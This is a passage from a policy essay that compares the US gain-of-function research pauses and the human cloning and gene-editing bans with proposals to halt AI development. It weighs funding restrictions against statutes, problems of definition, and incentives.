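Part of the delay came from a disagreement about risk. At a workshop in 2015, Lipsitch presented estimates of the chance that an accident would start a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The pause's design also made delay easy, because it would end when the government adopted a new policy and there was no consequence if the government was late. The White House issued general guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, and the health department took until December to turn it into a working review.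 NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December, after three years and two months.

The New Atlantis counts only three projects that went through the new review. Two had begun before the pause and were allowed to resume. The reviewers approved the third with changes, but its funding went to safer approaches. The magazine found no sign that the reviewers had rejected anything outright, but Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes a coronavirus proposal that they turned down in July 2024. Its author had applied in February 2022 and spent hundreds of hours on the paperwork. The reviewers refused partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

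The review applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the health department had not set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Funding agencies therefore had to judge for themselves which projects to send for review. The health department was also the only federal department to set up such a review.

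### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 policy

President Trump renewed the halt in May 2025. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Executive Order 14292 required agencies to end support for certain gain-of-function research by foreign entities and to suspend other dangerous federally funded work until a new policy was ready. NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use live pathogens directly.

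The new policy is dated 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules;
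2. disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The 2014 pause covered three types of virus, whereas this policy covers anything from bacteria to toxins. A new independent board must review any project that might lead to one of the seven outcomes before an agency can fund it.

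The policy's reach over private work is much more limited. Institutions that take federal life-sciences money must report dangerous gain-of-function work to the government even if somebody else pays for it, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules. A laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the first footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research in the United States, which means Congress would have to pass a law.

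The policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own implementation rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only the 120-day deadline. The suspension lasts until the guidance and the review board are both in place, so neither deadline ends it automatically. The 2014 pause was open-ended in the same way, which allowed it to run on.

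Scientists who disagree about the research have both criticised the policy's wording. Lipsitch, who has spent more than a decade asking for tighter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government means to chill infectious-disease research in general. She also objects on practical grounds that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

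### Two lessons for AI

Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, argues in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that the government let virologists push ahead without adequate safeguards and is now letting AI developers do the same. He wants companies to report dangerous incidents and the federal government to oversee models that companies use only internally. Eventually, he wants "speed limits" and "brakes", together with an agreement with China.

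Borelli is often closer to the sceptics than his comparison suggests. He cites gain-of-function research as a reason to regulate AI early, not as a model for a ban, and says the government should not take "that same extreme approach" to AI. He also wrongly calls the July policy an executive order, and he treats the research as the cause of the Covid-19 pandemic, which remains unproven. Mainstream scientific opinion still favours a natural origin, while several federal agencies lean towards a laboratory accident with low or moderate confidence. His argument would be better without this claim, since the accidents of 2014 were reason enough to want safeguards.

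Sceptics of a halt power can point out that the government's pause ran two years behind schedule and held up work that was apparently harmless. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that he had a grant on hold for months over a flu strain he considered low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu.

The pause did not cover some of the work that now worries people most. An NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology took spike proteins, which viruses use to enter cells, from eight bat coronaviruses and put them into another. NIH reportedly decided that this fell outside the pause. Defenders of that decision say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. The pause also did not cover private laboratories, which by one 2023 estimate do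 about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

These failures are a stronger argument against using funding to halt a technology than against halting it by law. The US government also has a legal power to halt some biological research, though it gets much less attention in the AI debate. Since 2002, anyone holding certain dangerous pathogens or toxins has had to register with the government, whoever pays for the work. In 2007 the CDC used this system to suspend all research on these pathogens and toxins at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in one of its laboratories. That suspension was far closer to Denton's order than the 2014 pause was.

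For AI, a funding pause would mainly stop academics who depend on grants, few of whom could afford to train a frontier model. The government could also refuse to buy from a company that ignored a pause, but the company could keep training models for its other customers. Borelli's speed limits would therefore need a statute. A footnote in the July policy says a complete stop to dangerous virus research would need one too.

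A statute alone would not fix the other two problems. Officials would still have to define dangerous work before anyone knew its results, and AI developers, like virologists, cannot reliably predict what they will get. The Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids this by basing its pause on the amount of computing used, which can at least be measured in advance. But the pause would last until a new department was ready. A similar condition stretched the 2014 pause from a planned one year to three, even though existing agencies were doing the work. An expiry date that only Congress could extend would limit such delays, but the pause might then end before the rules were ready.

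## Human cloning bans: forbidding one defined act

Many countries have statutes that completely ban reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. Biologists in 1974 and virologists in 2014 faced no such legal ban. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. No other case here has as good a record, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the law.

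In February 1997, researchers at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell and placed the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. In principle, doctors could do the same with human cells. Scientists could also stop early and take stem cells from the embryo, which is known as research cloning. Almost all politicians opposed cloning children, but they disagreed bitterly about research cloning, and this disagreement shaped most of the law.

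### American law after Dolly

In March 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. The funding ban left privately funded work legal, as did the later gain-of-function pause.

The following January a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, announced that he would clone a human being. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, claimed that it already had the power to stop him. The FDA's *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998) told research ethics boards that nobody could start such a study without applying to the agency, which would refuse permission until the safety questions were resolved. If the claim was sound, the FDA had a standing power to halt human cloning at private clinics.

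The FDA's claim of authority over human cloning may not have been legally sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) reports that some legal scholars saw little basis for treating a cloned embryo as a drug. The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS) also points out that the FDA has to judge safety and effectiveness rather than ethics, so its grounds for refusing permission would weaken if cloning became safer. No court has settled the question. The claim still had some effect. In April 2001 the FDA investigated a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, belonging to Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelian sect, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards. But in 1998 senators had also cited the claim as a reason to postpone a law on cloning.

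Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning, including for research. It passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate took no action either time. In 2007 the House rejected, by 213 votes to 204, a narrower bill that would have banned only reproductive cloning. The New Atlantis' *Part Four* explains that critics called such narrow bills "clone-and-kill" laws because under them researchers could only freeze or destroy a cloned embryo.

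The United States therefore still has no federal law against cloning a child, even though the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended one in 2002. An AI ban could fail in the same way if legislators agreed that nobody should build a system beyond human control but disagreed about how much of the research leading up to it to allow.

Seventeen states had their own bans in 2015, and seven of them also banned research cloning, according to the latest full count, in The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws (2015). More than half the states had no cloning law. A bill that would add New York to the list was introduced in February 2025 and was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A05987* (2025).

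Governments also disagreed about research cloning. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States and others wanted it to cover research cloning too.

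In 2005, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against "all forms of human cloning" by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (*United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005). The declaration has no legal force. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that Britain voted against it because it made no allowance for research cloning.

### Nineteen days in Britain

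In Britain, a 1990 law already barred anyone from creating or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The government assumed that the Authority could prevent reproductive cloning by refusing to license it. But the law defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all cloning, went to court to expose the gap.

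- **15 November 2001:** Mr Justice Crane ruled in the High Court that the 1990 law did not cover cloned embryos. The campaign group Human Genetics Alert (2001) warned that Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who wanted to clone babies, could start work in Britain that day.
- **21 November:** The government introduced a bill in the House of Lords.
- **26 November:** The Lords took the bill through all its stages in one day.
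- **29 November:** The House of Commons did the same.
- **4 December:** The ban became law, 19 days after the ruling.

The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it an offence to place in a woman any embryo created "other than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Department of Health's official notes to the law (2001). Research cloning stayed unregulated until 18 January 2002, when the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's ruling.

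In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal. The legal scholar Emily Jackson explains the reasoning in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*. The judges held that the words about fertilisation set when regulation began and did not exclude embryos made in another way, a possibility that had not occurred to anyone in 1990.

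So the regulator had the power all along but could not use it while a court said otherwise. Advocates of a halt power over AI can fairly take this as a warning about definitions. The Kill Switch Act and the Sanders–Casar pause both rely on computing thresholds. If developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with less computing, those laws could become as outdated as Britain's definition of an embryo. Parliament avoided repeating the mistake in its cloning ban by prohibiting every method except fertilisation. Most American cloning bills instead described the technique used to make Dolly.

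Sceptics can reply that Parliament closed the gap in under three weeks, so a country may not need to set up a halt power in advance. That depends on the country and the subject. The British government controlled the Commons and had already promised a ban, the bill was very short, and no established industry wanted to clone children. In the 29 years since Dolly, Congress has not passed a ban on cloning children, though almost all its members oppose it. A bill to stop the largest AI companies would have powerful opponents.

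### Why nobody has cloned a child

Several people have claimed to have cloned a human, or to have come close. Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve in December 2002 and later claimed 13 living clones. Antinori claimed three pregnancies, which his former partner Panos Zavos disputed. In January 2004 Zavos said he had implanted a cloned embryo himself, and two weeks later he said the pregnancy had failed. All of them worked outside the scientific mainstream, and Hank Greely, in his Stanford Law School post on Asilomar, saw "no good reason to believe they succeeded". Clonaid's claim is especially doubtful because it never let anybody test the children, when a DNA comparison would have proved the claim.

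Biology alone would have stopped most attempts at human cloning. The Roslin team started with 277 eggs, got 29 embryos suitable for transfer, and produced one lamb, Dolly. Monkeys are a closer guide to humans. In January 2018, scientists in Shanghai announced the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, after transferring 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, it transferred 181 embryos into 42 surrogates. Two infants were born, but both soon died. The adult result is more relevant because copying an existing person requires cells from someone already born. A clinic with the same results would put dozens of women through pregnancies and miscarriages without producing a surviving child.

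Scientists who tried to clone a human also risked their careers. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* discusses a 1998 *WIRED* story that imagined university biologists secretly cloning a girl. Karpf points out that a real team would have had to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports, and that every member would have been fired. Few people wanted cloned children, either. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* says that cloning children "is not part of any respectable research agenda", and polls consistently found overwhelming public opposition. Most infertile couples already had other options, such as IVF and donated eggs or sperm.

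In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon became the first to get stem cells from cloned human embryos. The state had no law on cloning, and the only federal obstacle to implanting an embryo was the FDA's disputed claim of authority. No one is known to have tried. This is rough evidence, but it suggests that the bans did less to deter reproductive cloning than the low success rate, the lack of demand and the certainty of disgrace. The law probably did matter for people on the fringe who cared little about disgrace, as the closure of Clonaid's laboratory suggests.

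The bans may matter more in future. MIT Technology Review has reported that R3 Bio, a Californian startup, discussed growing cloned human bodies without functioning brains to supply replacement organs. The company categorically denies this, according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*. If anyone tried it with an artificial womb, Illinois's ban might not apply, because it forbids transferring a cloned embryo "to a uterus". Iowa's ban also covers any substitute for a uterus.

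### The gene-edited children of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV. He did this even though Chinese health ministry rules already forbade altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, and scientists around the world had warned against it.

The difference from cloning is largely technical. By 2018 many laboratories could edit an embryo's genes cheaply using CRISPR, and an edited embryo had a reasonable chance of becoming a baby. A scientist needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic. The Chinese rules were also weak. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, a review of Chinese embryo regulation, notes that some official documents in this field had no legal force. The ministry's rules carried no specific criminal penalty,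 so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison.

China then changed its criminal law so that, since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has carried up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. This is probably the most important recent change in cloning law anywhere, because China has some of the laboratories best able to attempt human cloning.

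The United States still relies on a funding restriction. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that would produce gene-edited children. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes the 2020 spending law that renewed the bar. A trial cannot lawfully begin without an application, so the restriction works as a ban if the FDA has jurisdiction.

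The gene-editing case is the more worrying of the two for AI. It suggests that rules and professional disgust may prevent an act while it is very difficult, then fail once a single determined person can do it. This is a bigger concern for models with public weights, which one person can modify, than for frontier training.

### Refusing a technology that people want

Advocates of stopping AI cite the cloning bans mainly to rebut the claim that a technology is inevitable. In 1998 Seed said that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he did not. Karpf says Sam Altman makes the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) lists cloning among the technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that prohibition alone seldom stops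 a technology from spreading, but counts cloning as a red line that has worked.

The record supports a modest version of this claim. Rival states, including China, Britain and much of the United States, outlawed the same act without a worldwide treaty, so people who confidently predict that a technology is unstoppable can be wrong.

But none of those states gave up much. A cloned child offers no military advantage and little profit, so governments had no reason to cheat or to fear that others would. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, uses cloning as evidence that restraint is possible, but concedes that the economic and military incentives for AGI might far exceed those in earlier cases. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2025. Karpf argues that cloning failed because basic science depends on public money, which governments could withhold. This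 weakens the comparison further, because AI companies have raised their money privately.

In 2025, Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, gave an extreme version of the incentives argument. It argued that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, whatever anyone decides. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) rejects this as determinism and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Cloning cannot settle that dispute because the incentives to clone humans were weak to begin with.

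A better reply for advocates is that the incentives to build superintelligence may be weaker than they look. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, because a country gains nothing by winning the race if it then loses control of its system. The argument holds only if governments believe the danger is real and can check that their rivals have stopped, and cloning did not test either condition.

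Cloning was also easier to define, despite Britain's trouble with the word "embryo". The British offence is a single physical act in a clinic, and if it succeeds, the evidence is a child whose DNA anyone with permission can test. Training an AI model involves no comparable single act, and there is no similarly simple test for the result. *From Slaves to Synths?* doubts that the law can easily define when software has become too much like a human mind, which is roughly what the Sanders–Casar ban would have to do.

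Some sceptics worry that an AI ban could last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts the temporary moratoriums on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research with the cloning bans, which may never end. California's 1997 cloning ban offers some support for this worry, since it was due to expire in 2003 but legislators made it permanent in 2002. Louisiana, however, let its ban lapse in 2003, and nobody is known to have opened a cloning clinic there, though an AI company would be much quicker to take advantage of an expired ban.
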